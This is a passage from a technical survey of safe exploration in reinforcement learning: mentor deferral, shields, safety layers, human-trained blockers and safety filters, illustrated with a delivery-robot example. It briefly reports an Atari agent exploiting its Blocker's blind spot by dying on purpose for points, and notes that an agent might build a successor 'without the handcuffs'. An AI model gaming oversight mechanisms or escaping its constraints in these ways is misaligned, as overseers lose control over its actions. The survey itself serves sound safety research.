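Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the present moment. A short program can pick out the first time the robot enters the short path, so that moment is very novel. A moment in the middle of an ordinary delivery usually takes a longer program.

The agent gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. One possible environment behaves like the real one until a given program halts, then gives a reward of −L forever. If that program is short, the agent gives this environment substantial weight. This reverses the proof that an optimal agent must try everything, which relies on the possibility that the next attempt leads to very high rewards.

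The agent defers to a mentor in two cases.

- *For safety:* a mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's expected value is −1 or lower. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L for ever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so this happens whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough.
- *For exploration:* at step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

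Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. For any ε above 0, the expected number of steps, out of the first T, at which it falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The expected number of deferrals for safety has a fixed upper limit, and the share of time spent on exploratory deferrals shrinks to 0, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, a mentor would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

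The safety result concerns any event E that a program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent, acting on its own, never brings about E before a mentor has done so. If E is a catastrophe and the mentors never cause it, it never happens. But each extra bit needed to describe the catastrophe doubles the required L, which also doubles the upper limit on deferrals for safety.

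The agent may need more than one precedent before it can cause E on its own. It can cause the nth occurrence only if n · log₂²(n + 1) exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors have to take the short path at least 36 times before the robot can choose it. If they never take it, the robot can't choose it, however safe it is. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may miss achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. The agent they analyse is also impossible to compute exactly, and it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

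### How much extra data safe exploration needs

In a more limited setting, safe exploration can require fairly few additional samples. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that first explores without any reward and then has to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. While the agent explores, the expected cost of each episode must stay within a limit τ. The agent knows the cost function and a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below the limit.

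Their method, SWEET, works as follows.

1. The agent follows the baseline policy and uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Once the estimates are accurate enough for the baseline, it considers other policies. It accepts a policy only if the estimated cost plus the largest likely error stays within the limit.
3. Among the accepted policies, it follows the one whose results it is least sure of, then updates its estimates.
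4. It stops when it is sufficiently sure about all the accepted policies.

Suppose the environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. Scale rewards and costs so that neither can exceed 1 in total over an episode. If the safety limit applies only during exploration, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best return is at most about

(HS²A / Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

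leaving out logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The best comparable bound without a safety limit is HS²A/ε². The number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode therefore enter both bounds in the same way, which is why Huang and colleagues speak of "nearly no additional" data.

The constant factor can still be large. With a 5% limit on crashes and a long path that never crashes, Δ is 0.05 and 1/Δ² is 400. The bound on the number of trips is then at least 400 times what it would be without the limit, although the robot may need fewer in practice.

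The paper's guarantee of "zero constraint violation" also applies only to expected cost. With high probability, every policy the agent follows while exploring stays within the limit on expected cost, but a limit on an average still allows some crashes. If the company tolerates no crashes, the baseline has no margin below the limit and the theorem does not apply. The proof also relies on each episode starting afresh, so somebody has to replace the robot after a crash.

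### How weak the demand has to be

The destruction theorem and the SWEET bound are compatible because they concern different goals in different environments. Cohen and colleagues require full optimality in any computable environment, with no resets. Huang and colleagues allow resets and some expected harm in a much simpler class of environments, and give the agent a safe policy to start from. Together, these results mean the second demand can require only that the agent keep trying some new things, because trying everything in a dangerous environment leads to destruction. Under Huang and colleagues' assumptions, this limited exploration is enough to find a near-optimal policy.

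The demand as stated is weak enough to satisfy easily, but satisfying it may bring little benefit. The company could close the short path permanently and let the robot experiment with its speed on the long one. That would count as exploration, but the robot would lose 2 on every trip if the short path were safe.

A somewhat stronger version would require that the agent be able to reopen any closed action if the evidence supports it. The destruction theorem does not rule this out, because the agent can get that evidence without trying the action. A region that grows with new measurements meets this requirement, and so does an agent that waits for its mentors to try an action first, but a fixed list of banned actions does not.

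Even then, the agent may never get the evidence. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input is far enough from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks to 0. Such an agent has no safe way to find out what it is missing unless someone tells it.

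## Overriding unsafe actions

An override takes each action the agent proposes and either passes it to the environment or replaces it with a safe one, leaving the reward function unchanged. Whenever the delivery robot chose the short path, an override would send it down the long one. It is hard to know which actions to replace, and the methods below differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from.

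### Shields built from a specification

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) build the override, which they call a shield, before training starts. The engineer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what may happen over time. The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a rough model of the environment that includes only what matters for safety.

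Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. One of the rules about the valve reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so a valve that closes has to stay closed for two more seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

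A program turns the specification and the abstraction into a game. An opponent chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the abstraction, and a controller chooses the valve setting.

1. The program starts with all the states that break no rule.
2. It deletes every state from which the opponent can force the controller out of the remaining ones.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

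The controller can stay in the remaining states for ever, so they are the safe set within the abstraction. The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states whatever the opponent does. For example, it stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if the action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the abstraction. A vague abstraction therefore produces a cautious shield. For example, if the abstraction specified only that any trip outdoors may end in a crash, the shield would block both of the delivery robot's paths.

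When the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalise the agent or give it the ordinary reward for the replacement action. The second option leaves the task reward unchanged. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one. On a grid with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route.

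In the other tests, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. Agents learned the best way to run the water tank with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In a maze modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode. Each shield took less than seven seconds to compute, though these were small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that a shield needs an approximate model of the dangers, and argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state.

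### A safety layer for continuous actions

A shield of this kind chooses from a finite list of actions, but a speed or a steering angle can take infinitely many values. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, handle this case with a safety layer, a short calculation that adjusts the agent's action after the policy has chosen it. The layer needs a measurable quantity c, such as a temperature, that has to stay at or below a limit C. A neural network learns how strongly the action a affects c in each state s:

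c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s) · a

The layer then finds the action closest to the agent's choice that keeps the predicted value within the limit. Because the model is linear in the action, there is a formula for the answer:

a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c(now) + g · a − C) / (g · g))

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, its limit is 0.9 and g is 0.1. If the agent proposes a speed of 1, the predicted position is 0.95. Then λ is 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the layer cuts the speed to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to the limit. With several limits, the formula assumes that at most one matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues found that this assumption caused no trouble, even near corners.

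The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions on each of four simulated tasks, two with a ball chasing a target and two with a spaceship flying between walls. With the safety layer, the agent broke no limit in any of ten training runs on each task. Penalizing the agent near the boundaries instead left many violations at all six distances tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, since the others kept hitting a wall and ending the episode.

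The count of zero excludes the random episodes used to train the network, many of which could end at a boundary. Dalal and colleagues reply that a cautious backup controller would take over there in a real data centre. The layer also checks only one step ahead. It worked on the spaceship because Dalal and colleagues set the limit a little before each wall, which left room to brake. It would intervene too late for the speeding car in Thomas and colleagues' example.

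### A person who blocks actions

Some dangers are hard to specify or measure but easy for a person to recognise. *Trial without Error* tests human blocking on three Atari games and designates one outcome in each as catastrophic. These outcomes are moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

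A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate those decisions and took over for the rest of training. Whenever the person or the Blocker blocked an action, the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. The scheme as tested therefore changes the task reward, although the blocking would work without the penalty.

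In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well with no catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also stopped agents it had not trained with, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the scheme reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because dying can raise the score. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get. The first Blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right-hand corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed there because the position looked too different from its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

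The labour needed is the time a person takes per frame, multiplied by the number of frames per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts the Blocker has to see. For Pong this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The middle figure was low only because an untrained agent tries to enter the zone so often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, with every fatal fall from a ledge counted as a catastrophe, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

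### Why a perfect filter costs no safe return

These experiments do not establish how much an override reduces return in the long run. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) answer that question in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* with a theorem about safety filters, which are overrides that work directly on the original states, whether or not those states are continuous. The theorem uses four definitions.

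- *Safety-critical MDP:* an MDP with a set of failure states. The agent has to maximise its expected return while the probability of ever reaching a failure state is exactly 0.
- *Largest safe set, Ω:* all the states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure for ever. In a state s in Ω, an action is safe if every state it can lead to, however improbable, is also in Ω. Call the set of these actions A_safe(s).
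- *Perfect filter, φ:* a rule that leaves a safe action as it is and replaces any other with a safe one. The result, φ(s, a), is the action that the agent carries out.
- *Filtered MDP:* the environment as the agent experiences it through the filter. If the agent proposes a, it receives the reward for φ(s, a) and moves to a next state with the probabilities for φ(s, a).

The theorem has three parts, which hold if every training episode starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

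1. The agent never reaches a failure state during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered MDP, as long as its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold there.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe and comes within ε of the best safe return.

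The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. The proof of the third, set out in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), compares two equations. The best value in the filtered MDP satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, φ(s, a)] }

and the best value that a safe policy can achieve satisfies

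V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] }

The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both maxima therefore cover the same options, which makes the two equations identical, and with γ below 1 they have only one solution. Proposing an action in the filtered MDP also gives the same reward as taking the filtered action in the real one. A policy that is near-optimal in the filtered MDP is therefore still near-optimal among safe policies in the real one once its actions are filtered.

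For the delivery robot, the failure state is a crash. The short path can lead to one, so the filter makes the robot take the long path whichever path it proposes, and the robot earns 8. Since 8 is the best safe return, the robot has lost nothing by the theorem's standard, but it will never earn the 9 available on the short path. Oh and colleagues write that their result corrects a "longstanding misconception" that enforcing safety limits what an agent can achieve. They are right if the agent is compared with other agents that never fail, but the safety gap of 1 remains.

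The filtered robot also learns from the reward that the designer's function assigns to what actually happens. Its task reward is therefore unchanged, and it achieves the highest return possible with safe actions.

The experiments used a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Since nobody could compute Ω exactly for these tasks, Oh and colleagues had a program learn a fallback policy and an estimate of how safe each state is. They built two filters. One used the estimate. The other simulated taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop within 100 steps.

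The simulating filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The filter that used the estimate had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary agent whose episodes ended when it hit something. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the ordinary agent. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster than the others and earned clearly more reward, probably because the filter kept it from spending training time running into the wall.

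These counts cover only training on the task. According to the appendix of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, the fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the task. A company can reuse the filter for other tasks in the same environment, but the company first needs a simulator where crashes do no harm, or some other way to learn about the danger.

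### When the filter is wrong

A perfect filter requires Ω, because it can approve an action only if every possible next state lies in Ω. It does not require the probabilities of those states. For the delivery robot, it needs only the information that the short path can end in a crash and the long one cannot. But this is most of what the designer wanted the robot to learn, and experience alone cannot fully establish it, because even a thousand safe trips on the long path do not prove that a crash there is impossible.

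If an overly cautious filter always leaves the robot a safe action, the robot stays safe. The argument about the two equations still applies, with the permitted actions in place of the safe ones, so the robot learns the best policy that the filter permits. For example, if the filter wrongly blocks the long path and leaves only a third path worth 7, the robot earns 7. As with any permanent ban, the robot's experience won't reveal the mistake, because the filter sends it down the third path whenever the robot proposes the long one.

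A filter that is too lenient does more damage than its error rate suggests, because the agent learns to repeat the actions that earn the most reward. If the filter wrongly permits a dangerous action with a low reward, the agent will soon stop choosing it. But if the filter permits the short path, the robot will learn that it earns 9 and take it on every trip. The Road Runner agent found its Blocker's mistakes in this way. A filter tested on an untrained agent's actions can therefore look safer than it will be once the agent has trained.

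Removing even a perfect filter after training is dangerous. The filtered robot earned 8 for both proposals, so it has no reason to prefer the long path. If it chooses between them at random, it will crash on 5% of trips without the filter. If it keeps learning, it will learn that the short path earns 9 and crash on 10%. Oh and colleagues therefore deploy the policy and the filter together.

Penalising the agent for blocked actions does not reliably solve this. The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* received such penalties, but after mastering the game it still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. The probability its network assigned to the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped only when the researchers both froze the network and made the agent always take its most probable action. The cause appears to be the forgetting that Lipton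 and colleagues described, and it means that the Blocker must stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, nevertheless design their method, SAILR, so that the agent can do without the override after training. When the agent proposes an action that is riskier than what a known backup policy would do, the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm then treats the episode as if it had ended there with a reward of −1, so the agent learns not to trigger the override. If the agent comes within ε of the best return under this altered reward, its failure probability without the override is at most ε above the backup policy's. With task rewards between 0 and 1, the task return it gives up is at most

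2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the probability that the best policy would ever trigger the override. If the best policy would never do so, safety costs almost nothing. But no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound guarantees nothing once P reaches one half. SAILR also breaks the first demand, because it is the altered reward that teaches the agent to behave safely on its own.

### Shields that allow some risk

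The theorem about filters requires a failure probability of exactly 0, which is impossible in many environments. If the long path had a crash probability of 0.5%, a perfect filter would keep the delivery robot in its depot. A designer may prefer to set a limit on the probability of failure, but a shield that enforces such a limit is harder to build.

An early attempt, the δ-shield, blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a chosen factor. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that this does not guarantee any limit on the total risk. In their example, the lowest achievable risk is 10% in each of three successive states, and a risky action in either of the first two raises it to 19%. A shield that lets the risk double allows both actions, and an agent that takes both fails with probability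 27.1%.

They also prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can enforce the limit and still permit every safe policy. For example, suppose half of the delivery robot's days are dry and half are wet, and the company accepts a 5% chance of a crash. Taking the short path only on dry days or only on wet days stays within this limit, but taking it every day does not. On a dry day, the shield can detect that the robot proposes the short path, but not what it would have done had it been wet. If the shield allows the short path in both kinds of weather, it permits an unsafe policy. If it blocks the path in either, it interferes with a safe one.

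Heck and colleagues therefore weaken one requirement or the other. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other weather, so it allows the short path every day and the robot exceeds the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and never allows the short path. What they call saturated shields fall between these two. They are safe, but permitting any further policy would make them unsafe. One of these allows the short path on dry days only.

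To approach a saturated shield, a program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then reviews the choices the agent has proposed, in an existing log or in earlier episodes, and permits each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit, the results for an agent trained to ignore safety were as follows.

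| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield (a version that adds a fixed allowance) | 24% | 100% |
| Built up during use | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |

With a limit of 5%, the shield built up during use allowed 25% of actions, only slightly more than the strictest shield. All the safe shields in this comparison need complete knowledge of the MDP, including its probabilities.

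*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the probabilities are known. Their program samples every action in every state, calculates an interval for each probability that very likely contains the true value, and builds a shield that meets the limit even for the worst values in those intervals.

The shield tracks a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability of failure. At each step, the agent chooses a probability for each action and a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts these choices if the worst-case expected budget after the step is no higher than the present one, and every next state receives at least as much budget as the safest policy would need from there. This avoids the problem with the weather, because the robot has to declare in advance how it divides its risk.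 It can assign a budget of 10% to dry days and nothing to wet ones, which averages 5%.

If the program samples the short path 200 times and records 20 crashes, a 95% interval for the crash probability runs from about 6% to 15%. Based on the upper end, a shield with a 5% crash limit lets the robot take the short path on a third of its trips. That share would be half if the true probability of 10% were known, and it rises to about 44% after 2,000 samples with 200 crashes. A shield that uses only the observed crash rate is less cautious. In 20 trips, there is a 39% chance of seeing at most one crash, which gives an estimate of 5% or less. The shield would then allow the short path every time, and the robot would crash twice as often as the limit permits.

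In experiments on a media-streaming problem and two kinds of grid game, shields based on simple estimates often broke the limit when samples were few, while the robust shields met it but had lower returns. With more samples, the robust shields' returns approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The safety figures are rough, since each comes from 15 test episodes in each of three runs. The method needs a simulator, because otherwise the 20 crashes in the example would be real. Sampling can't rule out a rare event, so the designer has to specify either which transitions are possible or the minimum probability of any possible transition.

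*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) needs no simulator or other model. Its shield also gives the agent a risk budget, but it relies on a critic that learns from experience the lowest future cost that can follow each action. When the agent's choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. With a budget of 5% and an accurate critic, a robot that always proposes the short path would take it half the time. The guarantee limits only the expected cost, and the bound loosens as the critic's error grows. The paper proves that the shield reduces return no more than the limit itself requires, but only for deterministic environments. If the critic's initial estimate for the short path is near 0, the shield will let the robot take it on every trip until crashes correct the estimate.

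## What counts as domain knowledge, and how much safety needs

An override can block the short path only if the agent has learned that the path is dangerous or someone has supplied that information. The third demand, that a method not rely on domain knowledge, excludes hand-supplied information about a particular environment. Whether any method can meet this demand depends on what counts as domain knowledge and how much of it an agent needs to stay safe.

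### From a failure signal to a model of the dynamics

Safe learning methods assume six main kinds of information, which run roughly from least to most.

| Information | Example for the delivery robot | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure signal | A message after each crash | A person defines failure and a sensor detects it |
| Graded cost function | The force of every bump | A person chooses the quantity and a sensor measures it |
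| Safe starting policy | Always take the long path | A person writes it, or a program learns it from old data or a simulator |
| Known set of safe states | A list of streets where the robot can drive safely | A person supplies the first states and measurements add more |
| Symbolic rules | Never enter an icy street | Usually a person, though a program can learn some |
| Model of the dynamics | How far the robot slides when it brakes on ice | Physics, or a program that learns from the robot's movements |

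The order is only approximate. Anyone who knows a set of safe states and how to stay in it also has a safe policy. A perfect model of sliding does not define which collisions count as failures.

A safe starting policy can take over when exploring becomes too risky. The method in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* copies a mediocre controller and makes small random changes to its actions. Whenever the agent reaches a state too unlike those in its memory, the original controller takes over. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add a guarantee. Before each action, their agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the starting policy. If the total reaches the limit, the agent switches to the starting policy. With high probability, the expected cost stays within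 the limit in every episode, and the agent still approaches the best return the limit allows. The starting policy can come from old data or a simulator, but the proof also needs known bounds on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs change between similar states.

An agent that starts with a known set of safe states can explore outwards from them. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots that may slip, such as a rover on sand. The robot adds a state to the safe set only if the state appears safe, the robot can get there without slipping into danger, and it can get back. The method assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of slipping but not which places are dangerous.

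Symbolic rules protect the agent before it has experienced any harm. In *Don't do it*, one rule for Freeway forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above. Such rules reduced deaths or collisions in all five games, but not to zero, because they cover only the next step. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts can trap a player several moves before they touch it. When a program learned the rules in a short experiment on the toy road crossing, the agent improved about as fast as with handwritten rules.

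A model of the dynamics lets the agent calculate whether an action is safe. Some shields do this by simulation, like Oh and colleagues' filter, but require the backup controller to reach a region where it can keep the robot safe forever. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the exact model that earlier versions needed with a learned one. By the end of training, the agent had no safety violations on any of the ten test tasks, but there were violations early on, while the model was still inaccurate.

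Goodall's method also needs a backup controller and its safe region in advance. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics. The shield then overrode the learned policy at every step, so the robot collected the full bonus for not falling over.

### What "no prior knowledge" usually means

In papers, needing no prior knowledge usually means needing none beyond a failure signal or a cost function, as in Tessler and colleagues' table. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, write that their agent "knows nothing about the environment at the beginning". Yet it receives a noisy measurement of the cost of every state it visits, knows the cost limit, and starts each episode afresh. Plaut and colleagues also assume no prior knowledge, but their agent has a mentor and can judge how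 similar two states are.

Someone always has to define which failures are catastrophes. A robot that goes to the wrong address and a robot that hits a cyclist may both earn 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The agent can't learn this distinction by exploring, because it depends on what people care about. In the Atari experiments, researchers had to choose what counted as a catastrophe. An engineer with a real robot has to decide whether scraping a wall counts, then find a sensor that detects it. The robot's sensors may miss a cyclist who falls while swerving to avoid it.

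The third demand therefore has to permit a failure signal, even though a person defines it. A failure signal identifies harm only after it happens, so the agent doesn't learn from it in advance where not to go. A graded cost function is harder to classify. If it measures the force of a bump, it is much like a failure signal. But if it rises as the robot approaches the short path, the engineer has already told the robot where the danger is.

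### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the robot has a failure signal and information that the long path is safe, but no information about the short one. The short path could have a 10% chance of a crash or no chance of one, and the robot can't distinguish these cases without trying the path.

Let p be the probability that the robot tries the short path at least once in N trips in the safe world. Until its first attempt, the robot has the same experience in both worlds and so makes the same choices with the same probabilities. It therefore also has probability p of trying the path in the dangerous world, where the first attempt ends in a crash one time in ten. If it never tries the path in the safe world, it earns 8 instead of 10 on every trip. This gives two bounds:

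probability of a crash in the dangerous world ≥ 0.1p
expected loss in the safe world ≥ 2N(1 − p)

If the company accepts at most a 1% chance of a crash over 1,000 trips, p can be at most 0.1. In the safe world, the robot then gives up, on average, at least 1,800 of the 2,000 points it could have gained. If the company accepts no risk, the robot gives up all 2,000. The bounds hold for every learning algorithm.

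The robot also learns little from a single attempt. In the dangerous world, the first crash comes after 10 trips on average. If the robot decides to trust the path after 22 safe trips, it has about a 10% chance of wrongly trusting the path in that world and a 90% chance of crashing during the test. These are the only two outcomes, so the robot can make the test more reliable only by accepting a higher chance of a crash. If the crash probability is 1 in 1,000, an equally reliable test takes about 2,300 trips and carries the same 90% chance of a crash.

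Plaut and colleagues call the general version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* had already concluded that prior knowledge is necessary in such settings.

Despite this argument, the robot can avoid crashing by keeping to the long path, but only because it knows that path is safe. Exploring can also be reasonable. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and the robot takes the short path until its first crash and the long path from then on. Over 1,000 trips it gains about 1,000 points on average compared with always taking the long path, and it crashes about half the time. Exploring is then worthwhile if a crash does less than about 2,000 points of harm, as one that only dents a bumper might.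 If a crash could kill someone, the company would need some other way to find out which world the robot is in.

### Getting evidence without a crash

*Smoothness* is the assumption that similar actions or states are about equally dangerous, so an agent can use safe experience to learn something about what it has not tried. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) show when this assumption helps in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. Their agent must satisfy an unknown safety limit in every round, which they say is impossible unless it starts with some actions known to be safe.

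Those first actions must also be informative. Suppose an action is a movement in d directions and its danger is a weighted sum of those movements, with unknown weights. An agent that knows only that standing still is safe can never try anything else, and standing still teaches it nothing about the weights. But if it knows that all movements up to some size b are safe, it can learn the weights from small movements. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm then loses at most about (d/b)√T over T rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round approaches 0 as T grows.

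They also prove a general limit. Suppose the agent knows exactly how dangerous every action in its safe set is, but can't infer from this that any other action is safe. If the best action in the set is worse by c than the best action that is actually safe, an agent that must stay safe loses at least cT over T rounds. For the delivery robot in the safe world, c is 2.

Assuming smoothness also requires a limit on how fast safety can change, and the guarantee fails if that limit is set too low. In the earlier example, a reading of 3 made everything within 4 metres safe because safety could change by at most 0.5 per metre. If it can in fact change by 1 per metre, only the first 2 metres are certain to be safe.

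Even the correct value of L, the fastest rate at which the reward can change, helps little when inputs are far from familiar ones. In Liaw and Plaut's proof, the reward for acting is either 1 everywhere or 1 minus L times the distance from familiar inputs. If L is 1 and there are 1,000 rounds, all with inputs at distance 1,000, an agent that acts even once may lose 999, while an agent that never acts may give up a total of 1,000.

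*Warning signs* can reveal danger before a failure. Suppose that on each trip along the dangerous path, the robot has a 10% chance of crashing, a 50% chance of skidding without crashing, and a 40% chance of passing without incident. A robot that abandons the path after its first skid will crash with probability 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Without the warning, a robot that kept using the path would almost certainly crash eventually. But using the warning requires knowing that skids are a sign of crashes.

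*Reversible steps* let the robot test a danger in small amounts. For example, it might drive one metre onto the short path, measure its wheels' grip and back out. This works if the danger builds up gradually and the robot can identify which steps it can undo. Shinde and colleagues' robot can identify them because it has the probabilities of slipping. Without that information, a robot might hit sheet ice in the first metre and be unable to back out.

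*Information from other tasks* can show the robot what dangerous paths tend to look like. The company could use crash records from another city, but these help only if the two cities' paths are similar enough, and other robots had to crash to produce them. A mentor who knows the short path can tell the robot which world it is in.

These remedies all rely on knowledge, but it is more general than a map with the short path crossed out. The third demand, as worded, permits general assumptions. But these assumptions require numbers, such as how fast danger changes or how often a skid precedes a crash, which often differ between environments, so an engineer who sets them by hand for each town is supplying domain knowledge again.

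### Published bounds on violations during learning

Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the harm an agent does while it learns. Their environment has S states, and the agent acts for K episodes of H steps, or T = HK steps in all. Every state s has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and the agent should never enter a state whose cost exceeds a limit τ. The total violation is the sum, over all steps, of

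max(0, c(s) − τ)

Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. By the theorem, any algorithm whose expected regret is at most HK/24 in every MDP has an expected violation of at least order √(ST) in some MDP. For a fixed number of states, this bound grows tenfold when the agent acts for a hundred times as long. Xiong and colleagues also give an algorithm, SUCBVI, whose violation is, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most of order √(ST) + S²AH², where A is the number of actions.

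This bound measures total excess cost, not the number of crashes. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap g, SUCBVI's violation stays at order S/g + S²AH² however long it runs. The √T lower bound must therefore come from states whose cost is barely above the limit, which take many noisy measurements to identify. Crashes are easier to identify. SUCBVI treats every action as safe until experience shows otherwise, so with an exact failure signal the same approach would crash the delivery robot once and then avoid the short path.

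The theorem also requires the average loss to be at most 1/24, or about 0.04, per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. With the delivery robot's rewards divided by 10, a robot that never tries the short path loses 0.2 per trip in the safe world. That loss is too high for the theorem to apply, so the fact that this robot never crashes does not contradict it.

A second theorem measures how much reward an algorithm must give up for safety. For any α between 0 and 1, Xiong and colleagues construct a set of MDPs that an algorithm can learn with regret of order T^((1−α)/2) if it ignores safety. Any algorithm that keeps its expected violation to order T^(1−α) has regret of at least order √(HST) in one of them.

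Other papers give upper bounds. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the total number of failures under their method grows no faster than √(SAT), provided the permitted failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) considers a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses among slot machines, some of them unsafe. Its test eventually discards every unsafe machine, and the total number of unsafe choices does not grow with time. In exchange, the test sometimes discards a safe machine, and making that less likely takes more rounds.

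If an agent first has to find a safe policy for itself, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees the "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle only after an initial estimation phase. The paper's theorem for this case limits the total violation during that phase but doesn't reduce it to zero.

### How freely to use domain knowledge

If safety needs some knowledge anyway, an engineer who has it may as well use it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point about current systems, such as a self-driving car that has to train without a single collision. He says that using the engineer's knowledge to guide the training can solve the problem, and cites shielding and human blocking as examples. He does not extend the point to powerful AI, because he doubts that it makes sense to judge such a system's mistakes from the viewpoint of an engineer outside it.

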